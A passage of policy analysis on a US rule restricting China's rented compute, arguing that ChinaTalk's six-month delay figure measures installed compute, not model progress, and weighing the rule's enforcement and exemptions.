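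ChinaTalk's headline figure of six months is much higher because it measures the delay in China's installed compute reaching a given level. Its model projects that delay to the end of 2028, with a little over a month for every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops. A country whose compute doubles every year needs 7 months to make up the loss of a third, while a frontier whose effective compute grows 15x a year makes up the same loss in under 2. Reading ChinaTalk's months as months of model progress would therefore overstate the rule's effect on capability several times over.

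The rule's usefulness as an experiment will depend on enforcement. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems and gives existing providers 90 days to obtain licences, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will apply it firmly. ChinaTalk also says that Chinese laboratories short of chips may try harder to obtain American weights and methods. If the lag stays at 4 months, that could mean that rented compute never mattered much, that the chips were still reaching Chinese firms, or that copying made up for their loss.
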